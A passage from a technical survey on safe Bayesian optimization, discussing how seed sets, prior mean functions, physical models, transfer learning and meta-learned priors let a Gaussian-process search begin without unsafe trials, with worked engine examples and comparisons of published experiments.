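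Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constant L may be hard to estimate in practice, and describe a variant of StageOpt that certifies settings using only the GP. According to Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, the experiments for both StageOpt and the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt used only the GP. The theorems about what these algorithms can reach from the seed set S0 apply to the Lipschitz version.

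### Measuring only the seeds at first

SGP-UCB, an algorithm by Amani and colleagues, spends its first T′ rounds trying settings drawn at random from the seed set, so this phase is safe if the seeds are. In each later round, it uses the GP to certify settings as safe and tries the certified setting with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. It doesn't expand the safe set step by step from the seeds.

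Measurements at the seeds can certify distant settings if the safety function has a simple form. Suppose q is a linear function of speed and load, q = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. If two seeds don't lie on the same line through the origin, enough measurements at them determine both coefficients, and therefore q everywhere.

In general, the number of seeds needed depends on the kernel's features, the functions it combines to build q. If there are finitely many features, one seed per feature is enough, provided the seeds' feature vectors are linearly independent. A linear kernel in d parameters needs d seeds, and a polynomial kernel of degree p needs (d + p)!/(d! p!), which is six for a quadratic function of two parameters.

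The squared exponential kernel has infinitely many features, so Amani and colleagues approximate it with a finite number and derive a requirement of order (d + log(T/ε))^d seeds. Here T is the total number of rounds and ε is the safety margin that the best setting must have. Their experiments used two parameters (d = 2), T = 500 and ε = 0.01. If the unstated constant is 1, the formula gives about 160 seeds, more than the 100 settings in the experiments.

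The seeds' positions matter as much as their number. The length of the first phase is inversely proportional to λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the seeds' feature vectors. This eigenvalue is small when the seeds hardly vary in some direction. In the linear example, seeds at (1, 0) and (0, 1) give λ = 0.5, and seeds at (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) give λ = 0.005. The second pair needs a hundred times as many rounds for the same accuracy, because extrapolating from a small area magnifies the noise. If an expert places all her seeds close together in the middle of the safe area, each seed is safer but the first phase takes longer.

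The theoretical length of the first phase is far from practical. For the kernel and parameters in these experiments, the formula gives more than 70,000 rounds even at λ = 1, the most favourable value. Amani and colleagues instead ended the phase once the certified set had not grown for at least 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest.

One experiment compared SGP-UCB with StageOpt and the multi-constraint SafeOpt on 30 random problems, giving all three the same seeds. SGP-UCB had the lowest regret when the seed set was large and performed poorly when it was small. With a seed set of intermediate size, StageOpt did better on average. Without its first phase, SGP-UCB failed to expand its safe set properly, and its regret grew almost linearly.

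The theory behind SGP-UCB doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, and with enough well-placed seeds the algorithm can find the best setting even in a part of the safe region that SafeOpt could not reach from those seeds. But the expert has to know much more about the safe region. It may be easy to find someone who can name six suitable safe settings for a quadratic safety function, but anyone who can name 160 already knows most of the safe region.

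### Starting a search at the seeds' average

*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) uses seeds to decide where a random search begins. Each setting is a string of d bits, which could represent, for example, which drugs to include in a combination. The search stores the probability of drawing a 1 for each bit. In each iteration, it draws two candidates using these probabilities, evaluates both, and shifts the probabilities towards the better one.

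Safe ASNG starts each bit's probability of being 1 at the share of seeds in which that bit is 1, whereas ordinary ASNG starts every probability at 0.5. If a drug appears in seven of ten seed combinations, the search at first includes it with probability 0.7. The method keeps every probability between 1/d and 1 − 1/d, so a bit doesn't become fixed when all the seeds agree on it.

The average of several safe settings may be unsafe. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but toxic together, and half the seeds contain one drug while the other half contain the other. The probability of including each drug then starts at 0.5, and because the drugs are drawn independently, a quarter of the draws contain both.

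Safe ASNG therefore also checks its candidates. It fits a model to the safety values measured so far and estimates L as the largest change in the model's prediction from flipping one bit. It treats every setting within q/L flips of a known safe setting as safe, and moves any candidate outside this area to the nearest setting inside it. While data are scarce, it multiplies its estimate of L as a precaution. With ten seeds, it multiplies by about 8 for ten bits and 9.5 for fifty.

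A factor this large can leave the method unable to certify any points beyond the seeds. In that case, the method lowers L to the highest safety value measured so far, which makes all one-bit changes to the best seed count as safe. The search can then move beyond the seeds, but the data don't justify lowering L. Doing so caused no harm in the benchmarks, because flipping a bit there changed the safety value by at most 1 and every positive safety value was at least 1.

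The experiments used four standard objective functions on strings of 10, 25 and 50 bits, without noise. One safety function required a minimum number of ones in the second half of the string, which agreed with the objectives, since all four are highest when every bit is 1. The other limited the number of ones in the last quarter, which conflicted with the objectives. Uchida and colleagues ran 25 trials per configuration and stopped a run after 100 unsafe evaluations.

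In the first set of experiments, safe ASNG made no unsafe evaluations, but on the 50-bit LeadingOnes problem it reached its limit of 125,000 iterations without finding the best solution. In the second set, it found the best safe solution, while the competing methods generally reached the limit of 100 unsafe evaluations. It was initially slower than they were on one 50-bit problem, which Uchida and colleagues attribute partly to overestimating L from too little data.

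Both competing methods started from the same seed average and still evaluated unsafe solutions, so the average does not keep the search safe by itself. With 50 bits and the first safety function, a uniform draw is unsafe about 35% of the time, and a first draw from the average of ten seeds is still unsafe about 16% of the time by a normal approximation. The checks account for the rest of the improvement, but the test was easy because both safety functions only count bits, and the fitted model can represent such a count exactly.

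### What published experiments started from

The table lists where the initial points came from in seven experiments, and whether the reported safety results would include an unsafe one.

| Experiment | Initial points | Source | Do unsafe initial trials count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sui and colleagues, simulated functions | 1 per run | Random choice among settings whose true value clears the limit by half a standard deviation | None can occur, because the true function screens the seeds |
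| Sui and colleagues, spinal cord stimulation | Number not given | Well-studied therapies, according to the general description | The result covers patterns that StageOpt tried |
| Amani and colleagues, simulated functions | Seed sets of three sizes | Settings given as safe | The comparison reports regret, not a safety rate |
| Tokmak and colleagues (2025), simulated robot arm | 1 | Not stated | Yes |
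| Tokmak and colleagues (2026), simulated function | 1 | Not stated | Yes |
| Tokmak and colleagues (2026), real Furuta pendulum | 1 | Not stated | Yes |
| Uchida and colleagues, bit strings | 10 | Uniform draws, keeping those with a safety value of at least 0 | No, the count leaves out discarded draws |

The last row shows how much it can matter whether unsafe draws made while collecting the seed points are counted. Uniform draws are safe between 61% and 81% of the time, depending on the safety function and the number of bits, so collecting ten safe ones produces between two and six unsafe draws on average. These are harmless in a simulation, but on a real system each would be an unsafe trial, and a method reported to have no unsafe trials would have caused several before its first iteration.

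The simulations also differ in how hard a seed would be to find without help. In the 2026 simulation by Tokmak and colleagues, the limit excludes only the lowest 20% of the function's values, so a random first pick would be safe 80% of the time. In the simulations by Sui and colleagues with one safety function, a random first pick would be safe about 31% of the time.

In the spinal cord experiment, StageOpt tried no unsafe stimulation patterns in 564 trials with one patient over ten weeks. The robot arm experiment ran for 200 iterations and the pendulum experiment for 20, also without a safety violation. Each of these last two searches started from a single controller setting, and neither paper reports how many settings someone had to try to find it.

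## How can a prior mean function make a model expect safety?

A Gaussian process predicts its prior mean wherever it has no data, so an engineer can make it predict safety in some area by choosing a mean well above zero there. If the mean is high enough relative to the model's uncertainty, the certified safe set contains settings before the first trial, and the loop can start without a seed point.

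### The condition for starting without data

Before any data arrive, the model predicts a normal distribution for the safety measurement at x, with mean m(x) and variance k(x, x) + s². The setting passes the safety test when

m(x) / √(k(x, x) + s²) ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is 1.645 for γ = 0.05 and 2.326 for γ = 0.01. The condition for q itself, rather than a noisy measurement of it, omits s². The engineer can meet the condition by raising the mean or shrinking the variance, but either way is claiming to know something about the engine. Halving the standard deviation has the same effect as doubling the mean.

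The usual kernels give every setting the same prior variance. A constant mean then gives every setting the same ratio, so the model certifies either the whole space or none of it. The mean has to vary across settings for the model to certify only part of the space.

Many papers set the mean to zero "without loss of generality", including *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* and *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022). This is valid if the limit changes too, because subtracting m from q leaves a function with zero mean whose limit is −m(x) instead of 0. Keeping the limit at 0 discards any information in m about where the safe region lies. Bottero and colleagues define their safe set as the settings that pass the lower-bound test, plus a given safe setting x₀, which is the only member before the first measurement.

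The worst-case guarantee has a similar condition. If the RKHS norm of q − m is at most B, then q(x) is at least m(x) − B√k(x, x). Any setting with m(x) ≥ B√k(x, x) is therefore safe for every function in the class, so it is a known safe point. The difficulty is finding a valid B. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, there is currently no way to derive an upper bound on an RKHS norm from typical engineering knowledge.

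### A mean that peaks in the centre

Li and colleagues suggest a mean that is clearly positive in the centre of the input space and negative at its boundary, for cases where the user has chosen the space so that its centre is safe. Their version, for D inputs that each run from 0 to 1, is

μ(x) = 3.2c (−0.47 + sech( (1/D) Σ w_d u_d² )), with u = Qᵀ(x − centre).

The hyperbolic secant, sech(a) = 1/cosh(a), is 1 at a = 0 and falls towards 0 as a grows.

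- The vector u is the offset from the centre (0.5, …, 0.5) after a rotation by the orthogonal matrix Q. The mean is positive inside an ellipsoid, and Q turns that ellipsoid so that its axes need not line up with the inputs. Li and colleagues obtain Q from a matrix of random numbers between −1 and 1.
- Each w_d controls how fast the mean falls along one axis of the ellipsoid. They draw it uniformly between 5 and 40.
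- The factor 1/D keeps the ellipsoid from shrinking too much as inputs are added. With every w_d at 20, the mean is positive on 53% of the space for one input, 44% for two and 40% for three.
- The amplitude c scales the whole function, and they fix c² at 0.5.

The constants 3.2 and −0.47 normalise the mean function. Li and colleagues assume that real problems are rescaled to zero average and unit variance before their method is applied, so they want the mean function to have the same average and variance when c = 1. Their reference case has two inputs with w_d = 20, and the positive region covers roughly half of the input square. Over the whole square, the sech term averages about 0.46 with a standard deviation of about 0.31. Subtracting 0.47 and multiplying by 3.2 brings the average to roughly 0 and the standard deviation to roughly 1.

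Setting c² = 0.5 gives half of the unit variance to the mean function and leaves half for randomness. Li and colleagues draw the kernel variance between 0.4616 and 0.5 and set the noise variance so that the two sum to 0.5001. They acknowledge that the variances do not strictly add up for this mean function, but found the setting good enough for their purpose. The draws of w also disturb the balance. With two inputs and both w_d at 5, the mean is positive over the whole square, so its average is well above zero.

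At the centre, u = 0, so the mean is 3.2 × 0.707 × 0.53 ≈ 1.20. The standard deviation, including noise, is √0.5001 ≈ 0.71. The mean divided by the standard deviation is 1.696, which gives a safety probability of 0.955, so the centre passes at γ = 0.05. It fails at γ = 0.01, which would require a mean of about 1.64.

The pass at γ = 0.05 is narrow. If the total variance stays at 1, the ratio at the centre is 1.696 × c/√(1 − c²), which drops below 1.645 when c² is below about 0.485. Passing at γ = 0.01 would take a c² of about 0.65, so about two-thirds of the variation in safety would have to follow a shape fixed in advance.

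In the reference case, the settings that pass before any data are collected form a disc of radius 0.13 around the centre, about 6% of the square. The disc covers 23% of the square if both w_d are 5 and 3% if both are 40. The safety probability drops to 16% at the middle of each edge and 7% in the corners. Enough good measurements nearby can still raise these low values above 95%, which would allow a trial there.

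For a simulated problem with seven inputs, based on a high-pressure fluid system, Li and colleagues adapted the shape of the mean to each input, so it falls slowly along inputs where the safety function varies slowly. One such input has long lengthscales, between 1.59 and 4.77, and they drew its w between 1.57 and 6.29. For an input with lengthscales between 0.15 and 0.45, they drew w between 16.66 and 66.67.

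### What the mean was designed for

Li and colleagues use this mean to generate simulated systems, on which they train a neural network to choose measurements. They don't use it to certify settings on a real system. They write that, in practice, a domain expert usually provides the initial data from the central part of a safe region. The mean gives most of the simulated systems a safe centre from which a sampling procedure can draw initial data, which makes them resemble this situation.

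Even in the simulation, more than 99% of systems have a safe centre, not 95.5%, when there are two inputs and lengthscales of 0.3. The share is higher because Li and colleagues shift each random function to average zero over the space before adding the mean, which also reduces how far the function deviates from zero at the centre.

At deployment, the network receives an initial dataset from the real problem, and every GP that Li and colleagues fit at that stage has a zero mean. On each of five test problems, more than 95% of the choices the network made after receiving the initial data were safe. Li and colleagues offer no theoretical safety guarantee for the network, and their tests don't show that the mean could replace a first safe measurement.

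### What a wrong mean does on a real system

Suppose the engineer nevertheless uses this mean in the safety GP for her engine. She rescales speed and load to the unit square, sets both w_d to 20, and starts with no data. The model gives the centre a 95.5% chance of being safe, and it would give the same figure for any engine, including one that is safe only at low load.

She runs the engine at the centre and measures z = −0.5. The limit has been broken on the first trial, and only now does the model have anything to correct it. Take a kernel variance of 0.49, a noise variance of 0.0101 and a lengthscale of 0.3, all within the ranges that Li and colleagues use. The posterior mean at the centre is then

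1.20 + (0.49 / 0.5001) × (−0.5 − 1.20) ≈ −0.47,

and its safety probability falls from 95.5% to about 0.05%. The measurement was 2.4 standard deviations below the prediction, which should happen less than 1% of the time if the prior is right, so she also has good reason to distrust the mean elsewhere.

The correction spreads to neighbouring settings in proportion to their correlation with the centre. At a distance of 0.2 from the centre, the prior mean was 1.03 and the posterior mean is −0.30. The posterior mean is negative over the whole square, and no setting has more than about a 25% chance of being safe. The certified safe set is empty again, so the loop stops after one violation.

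A safe result can also shrink the certified set. If the measurement at the centre is 0.3, well below the predicted 1.20, its radius falls from 0.13 to about 0.06. If the measurement is 1, the radius grows to 0.23.

A wrong prior mean does much less harm in ordinary optimisation than in safe exploration. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) points out that an accurate prior mean lets a GP predict well without data, and that measurements update the prediction where the mean is wrong. On an accelerator with no danger nearby, that update takes one poor trial. Under a safety limit, the measurement that reveals an overoptimistic mean may cause an accident.

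How often a wrong mean would cause violations depends on the system, but experiments with a different error in the prior give a rough idea. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested, on 100 synthetic functions, a version of SafeOpt whose GP assumed too long a lengthscale, and safety violations occurred in 12.57% of runs. This error does not affect LoSBO's safety test, which uses a Lipschitz bound instead of the GP. A wrong mean can do harm earlier than a wrong lengthscale, because the lengthscale only matters for safety once there is a measurement to extrapolate from.

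### Optimistic, zero and pessimistic means

The table shows the effect of four constant means in the earlier example, with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and γ = 0.05. Distances are from the one measured setting, in lengthscales.

| Constant prior mean | Safety probability before data | Certified before data | Certified after z = 1 | Certified after z = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | Nothing | Within 0.48 | Nothing |
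| 0 | 50% | Nothing | Within 0.55 | Nothing |
| 1 | 84% | Nothing | Within 0.67 | Nothing |
| 2 | 98% | Everything | Everything | Everything beyond 1.9 |

Once there is a good measurement, lowering the prior mean from 0 to −1 shrinks the safe radius by only about an eighth, because the data outweigh the prior close to the measured setting. But neither mean can start the loop.

A mean of 2 lets the loop start immediately, but its main problem appears after a failure. The failure lowers the model's prediction only near the failed setting, so everything farther away remains certified. If most of the space is unsafe, the search can fail, move two lengthscales and fail again. In the example above, Li and colleagues' mean works better after a failure because it is already negative near the boundary, so one failure in the centre leaves nothing certified.

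*Stoichiometric growth of SrTiO3 films via Bayesian optimization with adaptive prior mean* (2023) describes this behaviour in a setting where no trial was dangerous, so optimistic predictions could only waste effort. On a test function, using a constant mean of about 0.2 instead of 0 raised the predictions in unexplored areas, which helped the search find further peaks. Too large a constant can cause unnecessary exploration and leave the search stuck at a mediocre result.

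Standardizing the data can also introduce an optimistic prior mean unnoticed. *What do you Mean?* (2020) describes the common practice of subtracting the average of the observations, dividing by their standard deviation, and then using a zero-mean GP. In the original units, the prior mean is then the average value observed so far. Suppose an engineer does this with three safe measurements of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Far from the data, her model predicts a safety value of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The safety limit is ten standard deviations away, so every setting in the space passes.

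*What do you Mean?* also considers the best and worst observed values as constant means. When the initial data are all safe, even the worst value is an optimistic choice. Li and colleagues' zero average is over the whole input space, so an engineer who has measured only safe settings cannot compute it.

In some problems, a model must be optimistic to learn. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr, et al., 2019) studies systems in which an action can make failure inevitable several steps before it happens. One example is a hovering spaceship that gravity pulls more strongly near the ground, so at some heights it has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. A state's safety measure is how many actions still allow the system to avoid failure for good. A GP predicts this measure for the state that each action leads to, and the GP's prior mean can encode sets already known to be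 safe.

After each action that does not fail, Heim and colleagues' algorithm records its current estimate for the new state, since it cannot observe the true value. If the first estimates are too low, it may record a value of 0 for a good action. The estimates therefore converge to the true measure only if they start at least as high as the truth. But Heim and colleagues warn that optimistic initial estimates encourage visits to failure states.

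Heim and colleagues keep the optimism out of the choice of actions. They derive two sets from the same GP, one with a low confidence requirement for estimating values and one with a high requirement for choosing what to try. If no action meets the higher requirement, the algorithm takes the one most likely to meet it. The algorithm can therefore start without a safe dataset, but they guarantee safety only after the measure has converged.

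*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) calls a similar pair of sets "pessimistic" and "optimistic", but builds them from the lower and upper confidence bounds, not from different prior means. With a zero prior mean and no data, no setting has a lower bound above the limit, while every setting has an upper bound above it.

### A mildly optimistic prior on Mars

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) shows how a prior can favour safety without certifying any move as safe. In the experiments, which use height maps of Mars, a simulated rover moves between squares one metre wide and must not climb slopes that are too steep. The safety value of a move is the height of the current square minus that of the next, and the move counts as safe if this value is at least −tan 25°, or −0.47 metres.

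The GP models the height of the ground. A constant prior mean amounts to assuming flat ground, so the expected height difference for any move is zero, which is 0.47 metres on the safe side of the limit.

The prior mean alone is not enough to classify moves as safe here, because the uncertainty is too large. The heights have a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and a lengthscale of 14.5 metres. With the Matérn kernel used there, the difference in height between neighbouring squares has a standard deviation of about 0.89 metres. The prior mean is on the safe side of the threshold by 0.53 of these standard deviations, so each move has roughly a 70% chance of being safe before the rover has measured anything. The experiments required a margin of √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations, so the algorithm still needs a seed set of safe states.

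A smaller standard deviation would have let the rover start without one. The expected flat ground would meet a ratio of 1.41 only if the difference between neighbouring heights had a standard deviation of at most about 0.33 metres. That may hold on a plain but not at the rim of the crater in this map, and a planner who could tell the plain from the rim in advance would already know where it was safe to start.

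### Means taken from a physical model

A prior mean deserves more trust if it comes from a model of the system itself. *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (2024) treats the GP as a model of the difference between the prior mean and the true function. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* says the prior mean can be a formula, a full particle simulation or a fast approximation of one, such as a neural network. Both papers aim for faster optimisation rather than safety, but a safety function can be modelled the same way.

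Suppose the engineer has a thermal model of her engine. It predicts that at some speed and load the temperature will stay 30 degrees below the limit, and its errors have a standard deviation of 15 degrees. If measurement noise is negligible, the ratio of margin to standard deviation is 2 and the safety probability is 97.7%, which is enough for γ = 0.05 but not for γ = 0.01. She can begin at any setting with a predicted margin of at least 25 degrees for γ = 0.05, or 35 degrees for γ = 0.01.

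The kernel now describes the thermal model's errors instead of the safety function. Its variance reflects their typical size, and its lengthscale reflects the distance over which they persist. If the first run comes out 25 degrees hotter than predicted, the GP raises its temperature predictions for similar speeds and loads by almost as much. One measurement can therefore correct the predictions for a whole range of nearby settings, provided the thermal model is wrong in the same direction across that range.

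The estimated chance of overheating depends as much on the assumed standard deviation of 15 degrees as on the predicted temperature. If the errors actually have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the chance of overheating at a predicted margin of 30 degrees is 11.5% rather than 2.3%. She can't estimate the standard deviation from the thermal model alone, and she has no measurements from this engine yet.

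A physical model can also be used outside the prior mean. *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control* (2017) uses a GP with a constant mean to represent only the unknown nonlinear part of a system's dynamics, then computes the safe set from both the GP and the rest of the model. With Lipschitz continuity alone, the method could hardly explore beyond the observed data. The GP is a stronger assumption, which generally yields a larger safe set but can be wrong in more ways.

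## Can simulations or earlier tasks replace measurements on the new system?

Data from a simulation or an earlier task can replace many measurements on a new system. An engineer can even use them to certify a first setting as safe if she knows how much the two systems may differ. She can't learn that from the outside data, so methods that transfer safety data usually still start from something already known to be safe on the new system.

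In the last example, a thermal model supplied a prediction for every setting. Data from an older engine can also supply such predictions. In transfer learning, a joint model connects the earlier system (the source) to the new one (the target). In meta-learning, data from many earlier systems determine the GP's prior. The source can also be a simulation. According to Stenger and colleagues, a fast approximate simulation can go directly into the GP, while a slow one can serve as a second source of data that takes fewer resources than real measurements.

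### A joint model of two engines

Suppose the engineer has already calibrated a similar engine. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, describe both engines with a single GP whose inputs include a label for the engine. Their main model, the hierarchical GP, writes the new safety function as

q_target(x) = q_source(x) + r(x),

with independent GP priors for the source function and the difference r. If k_s is the kernel of the source function and k_r that of the difference, two measurements have covariance k_s + k_r when both come from the new engine, and k_s otherwise. The usual formulas for the posterior mean and variance then apply to the combined data.

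Suppose she has measured the old engine so thoroughly that she practically knows q_source. Before any trial on the new engine, the model predicts a mean of q_source(x) and a standard deviation of τ, the prior standard deviation of r. A setting passes the safety test if q_source(x) ≥ βτ. With β = 1.645 and τ = 0.2, every setting where the old engine's safety value was at least 0.33 passes.

As with the thermal model, the engineer has to guess this standard deviation or estimate it from trials on the new engine. Li and colleagues (2024) estimate it. Their algorithm requires an initial set of safe target measurements, which they expect a domain expert to provide. They used 10 of these measurements in their simplest problem and 20 in each of the other five. Transfer as they practise it lets the certified set extend much farther from the same initial measurements, but it doesn't remove the cold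 start because those measurements are still needed.

They also test a more flexible model, the linear model of coregionalization. It models each engine's safety function as a weighted sum of two shared random functions plus a part specific to that engine. The weights can make the two safety functions uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The hierarchical GP always assumes a positive correlation, and can represent a poor source only through a large τ. If the source and target are uncorrelated, Li and colleagues expect a joint model that includes the ordinary GP as a special case to do about as well as the ordinary GP. They expect that a joint model without this special case may do worse.

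### How far one system's data can reach

The reason for bringing in a source is a theorem about GPs without one. Take N measurements whose root mean square is at most 1, a zero prior mean, prior variance v ≤ 1 and noise variance s². Let δ be an upper limit on the covariance between a new setting x and each measured one. Li and colleagues (2024) prove that, if δ < s√(v/N),

P(q(x) ≥ T) ≤ Φ( (Nδ/s² − T) / √(v − Nδ²/s²) ),

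where T is the safety threshold.

The proof starts from the eigenvalues of Kₙ + s²I, which are all at least s², so the inverse of this matrix stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/s². The covariances form a vector of length at most √N·δ and the measurements form one of length at most √N, so the posterior mean at x can't exceed Nδ/s². By the same reasoning, the data reduce the variance by at most Nδ²/s². With the usual kernels, δ shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the measured points, and for T = 0 the bound falls towards 0.5, the value for a model without data.

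In their example, ten measurements with s² = 0.01 lie in one of two safe regions, and the fitted lengthscale is 0.126. Beyond a distance of 0.563 from the data, δ is below 0.002 and the safety probability stays below about Φ(2), the level the test requires. The second safe region is more than 0.7 away.

Li and colleagues conclude that conventional methods never explore the second region. The bound alone doesn't prove this, because it applies to a fixed dataset and loosens as N grows. By the same formula, a hundred measurements give a radius of about 0.72, which could reach a region just over 0.7 away. But they also point out that in practice a GP certifies a much smaller radius than the bound allows. For the single measurement of 1 in the earlier example, the bound allows 2.9 lengthscales and the GP certifies 0.55. When they continued sampling in the first region, the certified set hardly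 changed. A joint GP did certify the second region, because it had source data there.

### What transfer achieved in tests

The table compares the hierarchical GP with an ordinary GP that started from the same number of safe seeds. Both allowed a 2.3% chance of an unsafe result per trial. The last two columns give the share of later trials that were safe.

| Problem | Source points | Safe target seeds | Later trials | Safe, with transfer | Safe, without |
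|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, 1 input | 100 | 10 | 50 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Random functions, 2 inputs | 250 | 20 | 100 | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Branin function, 2 inputs | 100 | 20 | 100 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Hartmann function, 3 inputs | 100 | 20 | 100 | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| One engine, two conditions, 2 inputs | 500 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Two related engines, 13 inputs | 500 | 20 | 200 | 93.6% | 95.4% |

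Transfer greatly enlarged the area explored. On the random functions with two inputs, the hierarchical GP visited 2.8 separate safe regions on average and the ordinary GP 1.3. On the Branin function, a standard test function for optimisers, the figures were 2 and 1. On the Hartmann function and the single engine, both models eventually covered the whole safe area, but the ordinary GP needed more trials.

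Safety was about equal overall, but on the hardest problem, which had 13 inputs, all three models exceeded the tolerance for unsafe trials. There, 6.4% of the trials with transfer were unsafe, about 13 of 200 and nearly three times the tolerance. The ordinary GP had about 9 unsafe trials and the more flexible joint model about 18. The joint model was overconfident until its second refit, after 100 trials. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting its many hyperparameters. Overconfidence is most dangerous at the start, when there are few target measurements to correct the model.

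Most of the simulated tests also guaranteed a helpful source. For the random functions and the Branin function, Li and colleagues kept a simulated pair only if every safe region of the target overlapped a safe region of the source and at least two of the overlaps each covered more than 5% of the space. The coefficients of the Hartmann sources differed from the target's by at most 7%. These results show how a good source can help, but not how often an engineer will have one. The two engine problems are better evidence of how often that happens because their data came from real engines, although the first used a model fitted to the recordings.

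The joint model would be slow without a computational shortcut. With M source and N target measurements, each fit has to factorise a matrix with M + N rows, which takes time proportional to (M + N)³. Li and colleagues fit the source's hyperparameters first and freeze them, so they can factorise the source block once and reuse it. The remaining computation grows as M²N + MN² + N³. For M = 500 and N = 100, that is 31 million operations instead of 216 million, ignoring constants. On the 13-input engine, the last fit took 18.5 seconds with the shortcut, 503 without it and 4,358 (over an hour) for the more flexible model. The shortcut suits the hierarchical GP because k_s depends only on the source, but it prevents target data from correcting a badly fitted k_s.

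### Learning the prior from many earlier tasks

Data from thirty old engines, unlike data from one, can show how much engines vary. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) use such data to replace a hand-chosen prior. Their method, SaMBO, learns a GP prior from the earlier datasets and passes it to an existing algorithm such as SafeOpt. They assume that the earlier safety functions are representative of the new one, for example because all are independent draws from the same random process.

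SaMBO first chooses a lengthscale and a variance for an ordinary zero-mean GP, using two measures. The first is calibration: at least 90% of unseen measurements should fall inside the model's 90% intervals, for example. SaMBO conditions the GP on the first t measurements of an earlier dataset, predicts the rest, and checks 20 confidence levels between 0.8 and 1. It repeats this for every possible t and every dataset, and averages the share of levels that pass. With ten held-out measurements, the 90% interval can miss one and still pass, but the 95% interval can't miss any.

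Very wide intervals would pass all these checks but be useless, so the second measure is sharpness, the average predicted standard deviation at the held-out settings. Smaller values are better. SaMBO searches for the sharpest GP whose average calibration is 1, meaning that every level passes on every split.

Each evaluation requires many GP fits, so Rothfuss and colleagues designed a frontier search that needs few evaluations. The search exploits the fact that a longer lengthscale or a smaller variance narrows the intervals, which improves sharpness but risks worsening calibration.

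1. It tests one pair of lengthscale and variance.
2. If the pair fails the calibration check, the search rules out every pair with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance, since these would be even more overconfident.
3. If the pair passes, the search rules out every pair with a shorter lengthscale and a larger variance, since these would be less sharp.
4. It finds the largest rectangle between the ruled-out areas, picks the next pair to split it, and repeats. At the end it returns the sharpest pair that passed.

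A first test in the middle of a rectangular search area eliminates a quarter of it, whatever the result. Rothfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the argument relies partly on an unproven rule of thumb that calibration almost always worsens as the lengthscale increases, provided the kernel variance is at least as large as the variance of the data.

SaMBO then trains neural networks to supply the prior's mean and kernel. For n earlier tasks with Tᵢ measurements each, the training minimises the average over tasks of

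−(1/Tᵢ) ln Zᵢ + (1/√n + 1/(nTᵢ)) · KL.

Zᵢ is the probability density that the learned prior assigns to the data of task i. KL measures how far the learned prior departs from the ordinary GP at randomly drawn settings, including ones far from any data. The penalty's weight is 0.51 with four tasks of 20 measurements each and 0.10 with a hundred tasks. With only a few tasks, the learned prior therefore stays close to the ordinary GP.

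Rothfuss and colleagues tested SaMBO on benchmark functions and on tuning the controller of a high-precision motion system. They report that the learned priors let popular safe methods make progress in significantly fewer trials without compromising safety.

The calibration checks do not test the model's predictions before the first trial, because every check conditions on at least one measurement. The learned mean might be high enough to certify a setting in advance, but the calibration procedure does not establish that such a certificate is reliable. SafeOpt still requires a seed set. If the earlier datasets come from safe optimisation, as Rothfuss and colleagues allow, they contain few unsafe measurements, so they mostly test calibration on the safe side of the limit.

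Li and colleagues (2024) used the approach to set the prior for safe active learning with data from a single earlier task, and it performed badly. Only 84% of its trials were safe on the Hartmann function, and 76.5% on the 13-input engine, where about 65% of all settings are safe. Li and colleagues note that meta-learning normally has several source tasks, which it needs to separate what the tasks share from what is specific to each. These results are a reason not to use SaMBO with data from only one old engine, but they are little evidence of how it would perform with data from thirty.

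### Starting from a simulated safe region

A simulation can supply failures as well as successes, because a simulated crash does no real damage. *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Oguz and colleagues, 2020) uses both kinds of simulated outcome for machines with many state variables, such as a quadcopter. In that paper, x is a state of the machine (for a quadcopter, its position, speed and tilt), and a state is safe if a given corrective controller can return the machine from it to a known resting state.

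1. They simulate the machine from many different states with the corrective controller switched on, and label each state by whether the controller succeeds.
2. They compress each state to a few numbers, usually two or three, that keep safe and unsafe states apart. For each combination of these numbers, they estimate the probability that the original state is safe.
3. On the real machine, a learning algorithm controls the motion while this probability is above a threshold. Once it is not, the corrective controller takes over.
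4. Data from the real machine then correct the estimate.

The update uses the real data both to produce separate safety estimates and to raise or lower the confidence placed in the simulated ones. A weighted average shows the effect in simplified form. Suppose the simulation gives a state a 90% chance of being safe and the real data give it 40%. If the simulation has four-fifths of the weight at first, the combined figure is 80%. If its weight later drops to one-fifth, the figure falls to 50%. With a threshold of 70%, the learning algorithm could enter this state at first but not later.

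The real machine reveals an error in the simulation when the corrective controller takes over and fails to recover, which is the accident that the method is supposed to prevent. Zhou and colleagues (2020) design this controller for the simulated model, since they know nothing about the missing part of the dynamics beforehand. They also assume that the resting state is safe and that the controller brings the machine back to it from nearby. The simulation enlarges the first safe set, but the known safe point at its centre comes from this assumption. (They note that training a policy entirely in simulation and then transferring it gives no reliable safety guarantee either.)

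In a follow-up paper, *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021) examine which states to simulate. Sampling states uniformly produces many unsafe examples, so the model tends to predict danger where it has little evidence. Sampling from the states a simulated machine typically visits reduces overall error but makes the model's predictions less cautious. They combine the two methods and recommend a larger share of uniform samples when failures are more serious.

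### A source boundary shifted by 0.1

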